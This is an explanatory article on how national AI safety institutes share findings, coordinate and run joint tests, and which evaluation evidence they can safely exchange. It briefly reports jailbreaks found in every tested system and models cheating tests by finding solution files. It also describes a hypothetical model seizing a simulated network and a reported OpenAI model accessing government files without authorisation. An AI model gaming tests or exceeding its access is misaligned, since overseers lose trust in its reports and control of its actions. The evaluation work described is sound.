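# Forms of cooperation between AI safety institutes: information sharing, coordination and joint work compared

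## What AI safety institutes do and how they came to work together

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI systems and study their risks. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. A year later, nine countries and the European Union, each with an institute or an office doing similar work, formed a network. Since December 2025 it has been called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network).

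The institutes cooperate because few of them can closely examine the most capable AI models alone. A few companies, most of them American, build these models, and people in every member country use them. The institutes can share their findings, coordinate their separate work so that the results fit together, or pool people and tools for joint work. It is an open question how much of this cooperation needs binding rules and a common body to apply them, and how much needs only a habit of sharing evidence.

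Most of these institutes are not regulators. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the British, American and Japanese bodies as technical government organisations with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. Their work covers research, standards and cooperation, all of which involve testing. Araujo and colleagues think the lack of regulatory power has helped, because it has kept the institutes small, expert and out of some political fights. However, an institute that finds a dangerous flaw can tell the developer and its own government but cannot order anyone to fix it. Critics also worry that working so closely with industry may make the institutes less impartial.

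### Evaluations, elicitation and early access

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) began by testing four things, according to Araujo and colleagues: whether models could help with cyber-attacks, supply expert knowledge of chemistry and biology, carry out long sequences of actions on their own, or be "jailbroken" (prompted to bypass their safety rules).

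Two findings from the end of 2025 illustrate what such tests produce. According to the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, models completed under 9 per cent of apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 and around 50 per cent in 2025. The time UK AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over one generation of models, although they still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. Capabilities and safeguards can improve together, so a model may become harder to misuse but more dangerous if someone does get past its safeguards.

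A score also depends on elicitation, the work of bringing out a model's full capability through better prompts, tools such as a command line, or further tuning. Two institutes might set the same model the same hacking exercise, but one gives it a single prompt and the other gives it a command line and a hundred attempts. The first may well report a failure and the second a success without either having made a mistake. Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, so the result is usually falsely reassuring. Members of the Network met the wider problem of differing methods in their first joint test in 2024, when they found that small differences could affect the results, according to the *FACT SHEET* on the Network's launch from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

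A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model before its release, while the developer can still fix faults before they reach the public. It can also give evaluators access that customers don't get. The released product includes safeguards, and if it refuses to help design a pathogen, the refusal does not show whether the model is capable of helping. Developers therefore often provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI, formerly the US AI Safety Institute) explained in May 2026. By then, US CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. Its agreements with developers also allow testing in classified settings.

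Almost all of this access is voluntary. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that UK AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. Access varies from one model to the next. UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026 but not Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, which no organisation outside the United States had received, according to a letter from the institute's director quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Later that month the White House asked both companies to keep new models from UK AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. The institute regained its access after 17 days.

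### Where the institutes differ

Unlike the rest, the EU AI Office enforces a law, the EU's AI Act. Araujo and colleagues note that it also does much of what an institute does: it has a safety unit, treats evaluations of general-purpose models as a core activity and represents the EU in the Network. This double role complicates cooperation, because a company that voluntarily gives UK AISI access to a model may be less willing to do so if UK AISI could share its findings with an office that has the power to act against the company.

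The members differ more in how close they are to developers than in law. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements with US CAISI, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their existing ones. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, this gave the center voluntary early access at every major American developer. UK AISI also has long-standing arrangements, but most other members have nothing comparable on record. In 2024 Araujo and colleagues expected the Japanese institute, and probably the Canadian and European bodies, to rely on evaluation work that the British and American institutes had done first. They did not anticipate how active some smaller members would become. Singapore's institute, which they had too little information to judge, has since helped to lead joint tests.

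Britain has the larger institute, although the developers are in the United States. US CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (2026) puts the budget ratio at almost six to one and adds that UK AISI has more than three times the staff. It also notes that the safety documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with several 2026 models credit UK AISI with finding multiple vulnerabilities and US CAISI with none. These documents may undercount the American work, some of which can take place in classified settings, but they suggest that being near the developers does not by itself make an institute the most useful tester.

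Mandates differ in stability as well as scope. The Trump administration turned the US AI Safety Institute into US CAISI in June 2025 but left its main duties largely unchanged, as FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* reported at the time. The center's position has been less stable in 2026. In June, a House committee advanced a bill to put the center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The same month, Transformer reports, the administration stopped the center from publishing its model assessments. By October the center had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and the administration planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Foreign institutes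 that rely on American findings have to allow for such changes, although they have no say in them.

The table lists the ten members. The funding figures for Canada, the EU and Singapore come from Araujo and colleagues and date from 2024 or earlier. They mix set-up grants with general allocations, so they indicate rough scale but cannot be used to rank the members.

| Member | Body | What bears on cooperation |
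|---|---|---|
| Australia | Department of Industry, with research bodies such as the national science agency CSIRO | Contributes technical teams to joint tests |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million |
| European Union | EU AI Office | Enforces the AI Act and evaluates models; €46.5 million in set-up funding |
| France | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) | Works within a national policy that puts innovation beside safety |
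| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute | Works on evaluation methods and standards; announced in 2024 that it would do no research and development |
| Kenya | The Network's founding texts name only the country | Joined in November 2024 without having signed the Seoul statement of that May |
| Republic of Korea | Korean AI Safety Institute | Pledged $1.8 million a year for four years to research on synthetic content |
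| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute, built on the existing Digital Trust Centre | $37 million in set-up funding in 2022; has helped to lead joint tests |
| United Kingdom | UK AISI | Voluntary early access; the largest known budget; Network Coordinator |
| United States | US CAISI | Voluntary agreements with five developers; $10 million a year; first chair of the Network |

### From Bletchley Park to Seoul

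The British institute grew out of a task force that the government announced in April 2023 to concentrate its expertise on the most advanced models. It became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, when Britain hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The United States announced its own institute at the same time. Japan followed in February 2024. The EU launched its AI Office early that year, and in May Singapore designated an existing research centre as its safety institute.

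These bodies had no common framework until the second summit, in Seoul. On 21 May 2024, leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) there, declaring a "shared ambition" to develop an international network. Possible steps included sharing information about the capabilities and risks of models, monitoring harms and safety incidents, exchanging or jointly creating evaluations, and setting up shared technical resources. Germany and Italy signed but did not become members of the Network, and Kenya became a member without having signed.

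The Network began at a meeting in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, with the US institute as its first chair. The members' announcements there included a pilot joint test and an agreement that risk assessments should meet six criteria, such as transparency and reproducibility. Governments and philanthropies also committed more than $11 million to research on synthetic content, meaning AI-generated text, images and sound. The largest sums came from national programmes (Korea's ran through its own safety institute and Australia's through CSIRO), so each government kept control of its own spending. According to NIST, the Network's governance, structure and meeting frequency were still to be discussed when the meeting opened.

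The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) lists research, testing, guidance and inclusion as the members' four areas of work. Under research, they plan to advance the study of risks and capabilities with the wider scientific community and share the most relevant results "as appropriate". Under testing, they plan to work towards common best practices, which "may include" joint exercises and sharing results from domestic evaluations "as appropriate". Under guidance, they plan to help bring about shared approaches to matters such as interpreting test results. Under inclusion, they plan to share information and tools with countries at all levels of development. The last two plans apply "where appropriate".

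The repeated phrase lets each member decide what to share and when. An institute can withhold a developer's confidential material without violating the text, and one that shared very little would be hard to accuse of a breach. The members also promised to act only in line with their existing mandates, and they created no secretariat, common budget, voting rule or deadline. The four areas do not include incident monitoring, which the leaders had listed in Seoul. In San Francisco, the members accepted a direction of work and an expectation that they would keep meeting.

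The institutes have kept meeting, mostly alongside large machine-learning conferences that many of the researchers they need already attend. In July 2025 the directors met in Vancouver. The Australian Department of Industry (2025) lists representatives of every member except Kenya. Australia and Canada had led the writing of a research agenda on AI-generated content for the meeting, and Singapore and the UK published the findings of a third joint test.

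The Network took its present name at a meeting in San Diego in early December 2025, where the UK also became its Network Coordinator. The new name reflected "evolving priorities" and a closer focus on the science of measurement, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. It also dropped the word "safety", which the British and American governments had removed from the names of their own institutes earlier that year. All ten members stayed. They can probably agree more easily on how to measure an AI system than on how safe it ought to be, particularly as the group includes one regulator and one government that is hostile to regulation.

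The members met again in Seoul in July 2026, where they presented evaluation tools and discussed the difficulties of testing AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. At the same time, they completed their first best-practice document, written for independent evaluators, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Three institutes published papers on questions the Network had left open earlier in the year. Singapore's paper covered how to test whole systems rather than models alone, Canada's covered how much evaluators should disclose, and France's covered what to test first when time, computing power and access are limited. The members plan to work next on best practice for evaluating agents.

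## How information sharing, coordination and joint work differ

Official texts seldom distinguish between the ways AI safety institutes can work together. The Seoul Statement has "cooperation" in its title, and in its opening paragraph the leaders affirm the importance of "international coordination and collaboration". UK AISI ended its account of the July 2026 meeting by calling for "continued coordination", which it described as "precisely the collaboration the Network exists to advance". In 2024 the British and American institutes combined several kinds of cooperation in one arrangement. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), they agreed to share information, build a common approach to testing, run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model and explore staff exchanges.

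Public administration also had trouble distinguishing these terms long before AI. Kaiser's *Interagency Collaborative Arrangements and Activities* (2011), a report for the US Congress, identified six types of arrangement among federal agencies and found that some laws require such arrangements without defining them. It quotes the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, as saying it could not make "definitive distinctions" between cooperation, coordination, integration and networking. In Kaiser's working definition of coordination, a lead agency directs the others. No AI safety institute can direct another country's institute, so coordination among institutes has to mean that partners adjust to one another by agreement.

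The wording matters because some forms of cooperation require more from an institute than others. According to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a think-tank paper from before the Network's first meeting, members could "collaborate" in many ways that are not equally attractive, and all of them take staff time and possibly money. An institute that only wants to know a partner's findings may not need to give up control over its own work to get them.

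### What changes in each form

Information sharing changes what a partner believes. One institute gives another evidence or know-how, and the recipient is free to act on it or not. If the recipient could file the material away without breaking an agreement or upsetting anyone's plans, the institutes have only shared information. The sender gives up exclusive control of what it knows, since it cannot take a finding back and has to trust the recipient not to leak it. How serious this loss of control is depends on the material, which is why *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) treats sharing as a separate decision and proposes different rules for different classes of information.

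When institutes coordinate, each still runs its own work and signs its own results, but it chooses methods or topics with its partners' choices in mind. One test is whether the institute would have chosen differently if it had expected its partners to choose differently. An institute that leaves biology testing alone because a partner is already covering it is coordinating, whereas one that starts its own biology tests because a partner's findings alarmed it is only acting on new information. Coordination requires an institute to give up some of its freedom to set its own agenda. PA Times' *Leveraging Partnerships*, an article on public administration, likewise describes coordination as agencies willingly yielding some autonomy.

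In February 2026, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed five questions. The Network's members coordinated by taking different ones. Each body wrote its own post, so the Canadian institute's contribution, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, could have appeared without the others.

Joint work pools staff, tools, data or access to make one common product. Work counts as joint if the product would not exist in anything like the same form without each partner. Partners give up resources and sole control over the conclusions, so an institute may have to put its name to a judgement it would have worded differently, or leave out one it would have made. Wisconsin DHS's *Collaboration Continuum* reproduces a matrix that the consultant Arthur Himmelman devised for public agencies, which shows how the demands grow. Partners that focus on exchanging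 information need not share any resources, while those at the most demanding level share all their resources as well as the risks, responsibilities and rewards.

### One new model, tested in three ways

Suppose a developer gives institutes A, B and C early access to the same new model.

If the institutes only share information, each tests the model as it sees fit. A gives the model one attempt at each of 100 hacking tasks, and it solves 20. B allows ten attempts at each of 100 hacking tasks of its own, and the model solves 45. C tests only biology and finds nothing alarming. When they exchange findings, C gains some reason to worry about hacking, which it never tested, and A learns that its result may understate the danger. But nobody can tell how much of the gap between 20 and 45 comes from the extra attempts and how much from the different tasks. If B stopped sending its findings, A and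 C would know less but would still have their own results.

If the institutes coordinate, they agree before testing that A will take hacking, B biology and C the model's safeguards. They also agree on how many attempts to allow, how to grade the answers and which settings to record. They cover three risk areas instead of two, and no one repeats another's work. The common method becomes useful when B later runs A's hacking tasks on another model, because the institutes can then read a difference between the two scores as a difference between the models. It does not help them compare a hacking score with a biology score.

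Institutes can agree on a method without using identical prompts. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a July 2026 guide from the Network (NAAIMES), recommends that evaluators always grade answers by the same criteria. Prompts and settings can differ between models if the aim is to find the best each model can do.

Coordination also creates new weaknesses. If B withdrew after the institutes had divided the work, A and C would still have their results, but no one would have tested biology. A shared method can also lead every institute to miss the same problem. When A and B worked separately, A saw from the gap between their scores that its test might be flawed. If both had used A's method, they might have agreed on a figure that was too low.

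In joint work, A supplies the tasks, B the computing power and C the staff who carry out elicitation. They run one test and sign one report. If A thinks that 45 solved tasks make the model dangerous and C does not, they have to agree on wording, record a dissent or delay publication, whereas in separate reports they could state different conclusions. In return, their finding has the backing of three governments, so a developer would find it harder to dismiss as one institute's opinion. They may also be able to run a test that none of them could have run alone. If B withdrew halfway through, however, A and C would lack the computing power to finish it.

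Joint work always involves sharing some information, but coordination can involve very little. One institute can tell another that it is covering hacking without disclosing what it found. An institute with sensitive results may therefore find it easier to divide topics with a partner than to exchange evidence.

### Depth and formality

Information sharing, coordination and joint work differ in depth, meaning how much each institute's work depends on its partners. Depth is separate from formality, which is the strength of the rules and bodies behind the cooperation. For example, two institutes could run a test together after a phone call, while a treaty could require them only to exchange a yearly summary.

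*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) divides the formality of international arrangements into three dimensions. One of these, obligation, is the degree to which a rule legally binds the parties. It ranges from unconditional duties to texts whose parties expressly deny any intent to be bound. Many working agreements between national agencies contain such a denial. States often settle for something in between, such as the climate convention's duty to limit emissions after considering national priorities.

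Precision is how unambiguously a rule defines the required conduct. A speed limit of 50 miles per hour is much more precise than an instruction not to drive recklessly. At the lowest level of precision, nobody can determine whether a party has complied.

Delegation is the degree to which the parties let someone else interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes or make further rules. A forum for negotiation involves almost none, a body that can only issue recommendations involves a little more, and a court that can make binding decisions involves a great deal.

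Each dimension can vary independently. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water is binding and quite precise, but it delegates almost no authority. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an East–West accord on security in Europe, is moderately precise but explicitly non-binding. Abbott and colleagues also separate all three dimensions from a text's content, so a non-binding declaration could have the same wording as a treaty.

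These dimensions define the two ends of the choice institutes face. Light-touch communication is information sharing with low obligation and low delegation. The institutes have few binding duties, make no joint decisions and employ little or no central staff. Precision can still be high, since an arrangement can include a detailed reporting template and remain light-touch if filling it in is voluntary. Formal integration combines delegation with high obligation, high precision or both. Its members accept binding or detailed rules and hand some decisions or tasks to a common body. The 1963 treaty is formal, but it does not integrate its parties in this sense because it has no such body.

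The table shows what informal and highly formal versions of each form of cooperation could look like. Most of the entries on the right are hypothetical for AI safety institutes.

| Form | Little formality | Much formality |
|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Institutes send each other findings when they see fit | Institutes must report certain findings by a deadline, through a common clearing house |
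| Coordination | Institutes follow an agreed guide if they wish | Institutes must use a test protocol that a common body can amend |
| Joint work | Volunteers run one test and publish one report | A treaty sets up a common laboratory with its own staff and budget |

A binding duty to share information would be formal but not deep. If institutes had to notify one another within 72 hours of finding a way past all the safeguards of a released model, obligation and precision would both be high, but a recipient could still do nothing in response. A clearing house for these notices would add some delegation. In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) suggested one for a more institutionalised Network, along with secure channels like those that the Financial Action Task Force, the international anti-money-laundering body, helps financial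 intelligence units to use. Institutes can therefore formalise the exchange of information while each continues to do all its own testing.

The Network's joint tests are the opposite case, deep but informal. According to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), Singapore, Japan and the UK led one on how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The page lists nine of the ten members as leading or contributing, but not the United States. No rule required members to take part. Such a test goes further than light-touch communication because the participants make something together, but it falls short of formal integration. Institutes can therefore do more than exchange findings without first signing a treaty.

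The Network as a whole is low on all three dimensions, and in 2024 Adan and colleagues thought it was better understood as a gathering of separate bodies than as a body itself. The effect of loose wording, such as "as appropriate" in its mission statement, depends on who interprets it. If the members let a secretariat decide what was appropriate to share, instead of each deciding for itself, the phrase would greatly extend the secretariat's power. Abbott and colleagues make this point about the charters of international organisations, where vague language often widens the authority that states have delegated. Conversely, a precise rule may indicate little delegation because it leaves the common body less to decide, as *The Concept of International Delegation* notes. Institutes that fear a strong secretariat therefore have a reason to want detailed rules.

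### Hard cases

Some common activities are hard to classify, usually because they begin as one form of cooperation and turn into another. When UK AISI released Inspect, its program for running evaluations, for example, it shared know-how that anyone could use or ignore. If other institutes adopt Inspect because their partners use it, they are coordinating. If several institutes build and maintain a version that none of them could maintain alone, they are doing joint work. NAAIMES recommends frameworks such as Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot partly because they make it easier for others to replicate results, a benefit that grows as more evaluators use the same framework.

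Staff exchanges can fit more than one form of cooperation. A visiting researcher brings knowledge to the host and takes some home, so *Safer together*, an article on how governments could strengthen the Network, lists such visits as one way to streamline "knowledge exchange". It puts joint tests in the same category. That category covers what the participants learn, but not their shared responsibility for a result. A visitor who helps write the host's own report shares expertise and labour, but the work is joint only if both institutes are responsible for the report. Joint work requires a common product as well as pooled inputs. Asking whether the work could continue if one institute withdrew is therefore not enough to identify it, because a small institute might be unable to finish its own report without the visitor.

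An agreed guide is a joint product meant to align separate work. The Network's members wrote theirs jointly; Australia, for example, contributed through the Australian AI Safety Institute, according to the Australian Government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). When two institutes later follow the guide so that their results will match, they are coordinating. An outside evaluator who reads the guide and uses whatever is helpful has received information.

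The guide also shows that a voluntary document can be precise. NAAIMES writes that evaluators "should" use 70 to 80 per cent of test items to tune prompts and settings and keep the rest for the final result, though a footnote calls these percentages a rule of thumb. Abbott and colleagues class technical standards as low in obligation and delegation but high in precision, and observe that parties have an incentive to follow such standards if they expect others to. The members have not agreed on how precise to be in every area. UK AISI reported in February that discussions had ended without consensus on how flexible templates for evaluation reports should be.

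A joint product may also depend much more on one partner than on another. The Network's guide builds on a draft by US CAISI. In February, NIST (2026) reported that the members' preliminary consensus reflected many of the center's efforts and that the center would continue to advocate for US interests. The guide would probably have looked quite different without the American draft, but it might have changed very little if one of the less involved members had left. The test for joint work therefore applies to each partner separately, and the answer can be a matter of degree.

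Relying on another institute's result is the hardest case to identify from the outside. An institute that reads a partner's result is sharing information. If it cancels its own test because the partner has already done it, that is coordination. If a rule obliges it to accept the partner's test in place of its own, that is mutual recognition, which is at the formal end of the range of cooperation. *Safer together* describes advantages of specialisation but warns that relying too heavily on a partner in a critical area could be harmful if political tensions ended the cooperation. An institute can become dependent in this way without signing an agreement, by not building a team of its own.

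An outsider cannot easily tell when institutes have coordinated, because the test depends on what an institute would otherwise have done. An institute that publishes no biology results may be relying on a partner's, but it may also lack the staff or access, or be keeping its results secret. Unless the institutes explain how they divided the work, the public record will usually show only that their topics do not overlap.

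## Which evidence institutes can share

Institutes can share some kinds of evidence with almost no risk and others only with great care. Lara Thurnherr, a researcher at King's College London, proposed a way to distinguish the two in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*. She addressed her proposal to the British and American institutes, which had the most direct access to developers and so the most to share with the rest of the Network.

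She argues that sharing can serve the sender's interests in three ways. First, it can build consensus. If institutes in different countries come to similar views on risks and testing, developers face fewer conflicting demands and have less reason to move to the country with the weakest standards. Second, it can earn trust. Other countries may expect a government with privileged access to powerful models to be open about what it finds, and may cooperate more readily later if it is. Third, it can add capacity. Neither institute has enough staff to study everything it wants to, and partners who see its methods and research plans early can take on some of the work instead of repeating it.

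These benefits depend on what the recipients do with the evidence. Developers face fewer conflicting demands only if institutes adopt similar methods, which is coordination rather than information sharing. A partner without technical staff adds little capacity, however much evidence it receives.

Thurnherr also describes two main risks. If an institute passes a company's secrets to too many others, the company may stop cooperating. An institute without legal powers would then lose the information, and even one with such powers might not know what to ask for. The other risk is a leak, which could help a rival state catch up or help criminals misuse a model. Even leaked safety research can do this, because attackers can use the same techniques that testers use to bring out a harmful capability, and the results can show rivals which lines of research are worth pursuing.

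### Two questions and three classes

For any information that seems worth sharing, Thurnherr asks whether it includes potentially sensitive proprietary information and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or increase national security risks. The answer to each question can be yes, no or unclear. If both answers are no, she recommends sharing the information with the whole Network. If either is a clear yes, she recommends withholding it from the Network for now, although an institute might still give it to one trusted ally. If neither is yes but at least one is unclear, institutes should decide case by case, according to domestic priorities.

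She sorts the main kinds of information into three classes.

| Class | Contents | Default |
|---|---|---|
| "No Brainers" | Lessons about running an institute, including research agendas; standards for evaluation and risk management; evaluation software; definitions of an AI incident | Share with the Network |
| "Gray Area" | Preliminary research; risk estimates and capability forecasts; detailed evaluation methods; results of post-deployment evaluations; results of pre-deployment evaluations, once the model is out | Decide case by case |
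| "High Trust" | Results of pre-deployment evaluations before release; access to unreleased models; reports of cyber incidents at developers; model weights and other proprietary information | Withhold from the Network for now; perhaps share with a trusted ally |

The "No Brainers" are mostly knowledge about how to do the work. For example, institutes could agree on how much damage makes an event an AI incident and when a system counts as having caused it. That would make it easier to set up an international reporting system later, without revealing anything about any particular model. Institutes could also agree on how to estimate a risk while each government decides how much risk to accept.

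The two questions concern only the risks. Once an institute decides that something is worth sharing, the size of the benefit no longer counts, so a single yes has the same effect on a minor finding as on an urgent one. This is a weakness if an institute finds that an unreleased model poses a serious danger to other countries. By default it would withhold the finding from most of them, although they might have the most to gain from an early warning.

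### Why release changes the class

Thurnherr puts the result of a pre-deployment evaluation in "High Trust" before the model's release and in the "Gray Area" afterwards, even if the result is the same. Before release, a competitor could learn from it what an unfinished product can do. The developer gave the institute early access on the understanding that the result would stay private, and may refuse access next time if it does not. A rival state could also use the result to narrow the gap with American or British companies.

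After a model is released, competitors can buy access and test it themselves, so an institute reveals much less by sharing its result. The developer may still object if the institute shares a detailed report without asking. The report may also describe weaknesses that customers would not easily find, so release does not make the result a "No Brainer" to share.

Releasing a model can make other findings about it more dangerous to share. A way past the model's safeguards is of little use to criminals until the model is released and they can access it. An institute that finds one has good reason to tell the developer before release, and afterwards to avoid sharing the details widely until the developer has fixed the fault.

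The distinction also doesn't account for models that are now only partly released. Anthropic described Mythos 5.1, for example, as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A result for such a model is hard to place in either class, because some outsiders already know what the model can do but most competitors and foreign governments do not.

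### One finding at four levels of detail

How much detail an institute shares can matter as much as the subject. Suppose an institute tests an unreleased model on a simulated company network. With ordinary prompts, the model takes control of the network in 2 of 40 attempts. After the institute's staff develop better instructions and tools, it succeeds in 12 of 40. Before release, Thurnherr would put the whole result in "High Trust". After release, the institute could share it at any of four levels of detail.

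The institute could share only a headline conclusion, such as that the model can take over a small company network without human help. Other governments could then warn the people who defend their networks. An attacker would learn that the model was worth trying but not how to use it, so the answer to both of Thurnherr's questions is probably no. UK AISI has published such conclusions. In 2026, for example, it reported that Claude Mythos Preview had improved significantly on multi-step cyber-attack simulations. However, partners who receive only a headline have to take it on trust, and they cannot tell whether the model succeeds nearly every time or once in a thousand attempts.

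An institute can share a score along with the method that produced it. For example, it could report that a model succeeded in 12 of 40 attempts at a task, and give the model version, the tools, the limit on each attempt and whether the safeguards were on. It could also give a confidence interval, the range within which the true success rate plausibly lies. With only 40 attempts, assumed to be independent, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 18 to 45 per cent. A partner that measured 35 per cent for another model would therefore have no good reason to call that model more dangerous.

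A partner can compare such a score with its own results but cannot fully check how it was produced. According to *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a pass rate alone does not show whether more engineering would have enabled the model to solve more tasks. NAAIMES warns that models can also cheat, for instance by finding a solution file left in the test environment. If 5 of the 12 successes were of this kind, the score would overstate the model's hacking skill. The method may also reveal something about a version of the model that the developer provided only for testing, so the answer to Thurnherr's question about proprietary information may be unclear.

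**The elicitation technique.** The instructions and tools that raised the score from 2 to 12 would be especially useful to a partner that wanted to run its own tests. They would also be useful to an attacker, and might work on other models. How sensitive they are depends on the technique. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists several, including changing a model's settings, training it further, giving it software that lets it use tools, and breaking its safeguards. A partner could probably receive the best settings without much danger, but a method for breaking safeguards could harm anyone whose systems the model might attack. Thurnherr puts detailed evaluation methods in the "Gray Area". Adan and colleagues were more cautious about methods for assessing national security risks, which they thought institutes might best share only with partners that already exchange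 intelligence and have suitable security.

A **raw transcript** records the task, what the model wrote and what it did in a single attempt. Sharing transcripts would let a partner institute check for cheating, see where failed attempts went wrong and judge whether better elicitation might have helped. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) emphasises the model's written reasoning, because the model's intentions often appear there before it acts on them.

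The successful transcripts would also contain 12 sets of working instructions for breaking into a network. The transcripts could expose the test tasks, which the institute may want to use again, and reasoning that the developer considers confidential. Removing the sensitive passages would take a lot of work. In one early analysis, for example, UK AISI ran agents based on nine models on 71 private hacking tasks, which produced 6,390 samples. A partner would also need the prompts, settings and details of the environment to interpret the transcripts properly, as *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) explains. Sharing these would add to what could leak. The answer to at least one of Thurnherr's questions would almost certainly be yes.

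*Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, a forum post from the time of GPT-4, criticised an evaluation group for leaving out transcripts and details of its agents. Its author believed that understanding agents better would make them safer, and that speeding up their development would do little harm and might help. This argument is reasonable for harmless tasks but weaker for hacking transcripts, now that agents can break into real systems. In September 2026 Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

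Sharing more detail about a finding makes it easier to check but also easier to misuse, though not always to the same degree. For many purposes, sharing the score and method may be the best compromise, because partners can compare results without receiving the attack. Partners that need more could send the institute questions instead of asking for the transcripts. For example, the institute could search its own records for cheating and report only how many of the 12 successes were genuine.

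### The Canadian case for selective disclosure

In July 2026 the Canadian institute proposed a more open starting point in a post published by ISED, the government department that leads the institute. The post recommends that evaluators be as transparent as possible by default and practise selective disclosure, which means publishing an evaluation's purpose and method while withholding details that would aid misuse or spoil the test. It addresses all evaluators, including companies and independent researchers, and is mainly about what they should tell their readers, whereas Thurnherr wrote about what two governments should tell their partners.

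The institute proposes that evaluators disclose, at a minimum, what the test was for, how they carried it out, which model and settings they used, how uncertain the results are, and whether they have any conflicts of interest. The level of detail should be in proportion to the system's likely impact and risk. One of the post's examples shows why evaluators should report uncertainty. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95 per cent interval runs from 74 to 89 per cent, so another model with a score of 87 may be no better.

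The institute also names three kinds of material that evaluators should consider withholding. Some datasets contain dangerous knowledge, such as detailed answers about making weapons. Records of adversarial testing can serve as a guide to breaking a model's safeguards. Test questions can end up in the training data of later models, which then do well because they have seen the questions before. Evaluators who withhold a dataset can still explain how they made and checked it, and perhaps add a few invented examples. The institute thinks evaluators may have to withhold a large proportion of their test questions to keep them out of training data.

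Evaluators withhold different information from different audiences. The institute distinguishes between the public, trusted bodies such as governments and evaluation networks, and the developer, which may need full details of a fault to fix it. It suggests that evaluators could securely send a method for breaking safeguards to the developer or to government institutions such as the Network's members, but should not publish it.

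The Canadian institute is more open about results than Thurnherr. It would have evaluators publish a score and the method behind it unless they had a particular reason to withhold something. Thurnherr would have an institute decide case by case whether to share evaluation results, even with the Network. The Canadian institute also seems readier to trust the Network as a whole, since Thurnherr leaves the sharing of detailed methods to individual judgement and Adan and colleagues would limit the most sensitive methods to institutes with intelligence ties.

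They also address different risks. A set of ordinary science questions contains no trade secrets and would not help an attacker, so it would pass both of Thurnherr's questions, yet the Canadian institute would keep part of it private to protect the test. Developers' trade secrets are central to Thurnherr's argument, but the post does not list them among the reasons for withholding material. An institute that tests unreleased models would need to consider both risks.

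The difference may partly reflect how much each institute has to lose. UK AISI, which relies on confidential access to unreleased models, was more guarded at first. In an early policy statement, *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, it said that it kept the details of its methods confidential to prevent anyone from manipulating the tests, and that it aimed to publish only a selection of its results. The institute has since published much more, including guidance on elicitation, so the gap between the two institutes is probably smaller than these documents suggest.

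### Who receives the evidence

The number of recipients affects the risk even if the information stays the same. As an illustrative calculation, suppose that each recipient has a 2 per cent chance of leaking a document and that leaks are independent of one another. If an institute sends the document to one partner, the chance of a leak is 2 per cent. If it sends it to all nine other members of the Network, the chance that at least one of them leaks it is

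1 − 0.98⁹ ≈ 0.17, or about 17 per cent.

The 2 per cent is an assumption, and nobody has measured the real probability. Leaks also might not be independent. If several members used the same insecure software, one attack could expose all of them. This would make the chance of at least one leak lower than 17 per cent, but the leak could be worse.

Recipients are also unlikely to be equally secure. Suppose that eight of them each have a 0.5 per cent chance of a leak and the ninth has a 10 per cent chance. The chance of at least one leak is about 14 per cent, but without the ninth it falls to about 4 per cent. An institute might therefore reduce the risk more by helping the least secure partner improve its security than by removing details from the document for everyone.

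The harm from a leak matters as well as its probability. On the original figures, sending a headline to nine partners is about eight times as likely to cause a leak as sending the transcripts to one. The transcripts would still be more dangerous to share if leaking them did more than about eight times as much harm as leaking the headline, which seems likely for a set of working attacks.

In her second question, Thurnherr asks what would happen if the information leaked, but not how likely a leak is. She considers the recipient only after the material has been classified by its content, when she allows institutes to share "High Trust" material with a close ally. A small group of members with secure systems could receive material too dangerous to send to all ten. A recipient's legal powers can also matter, particularly those of the EU AI Office.

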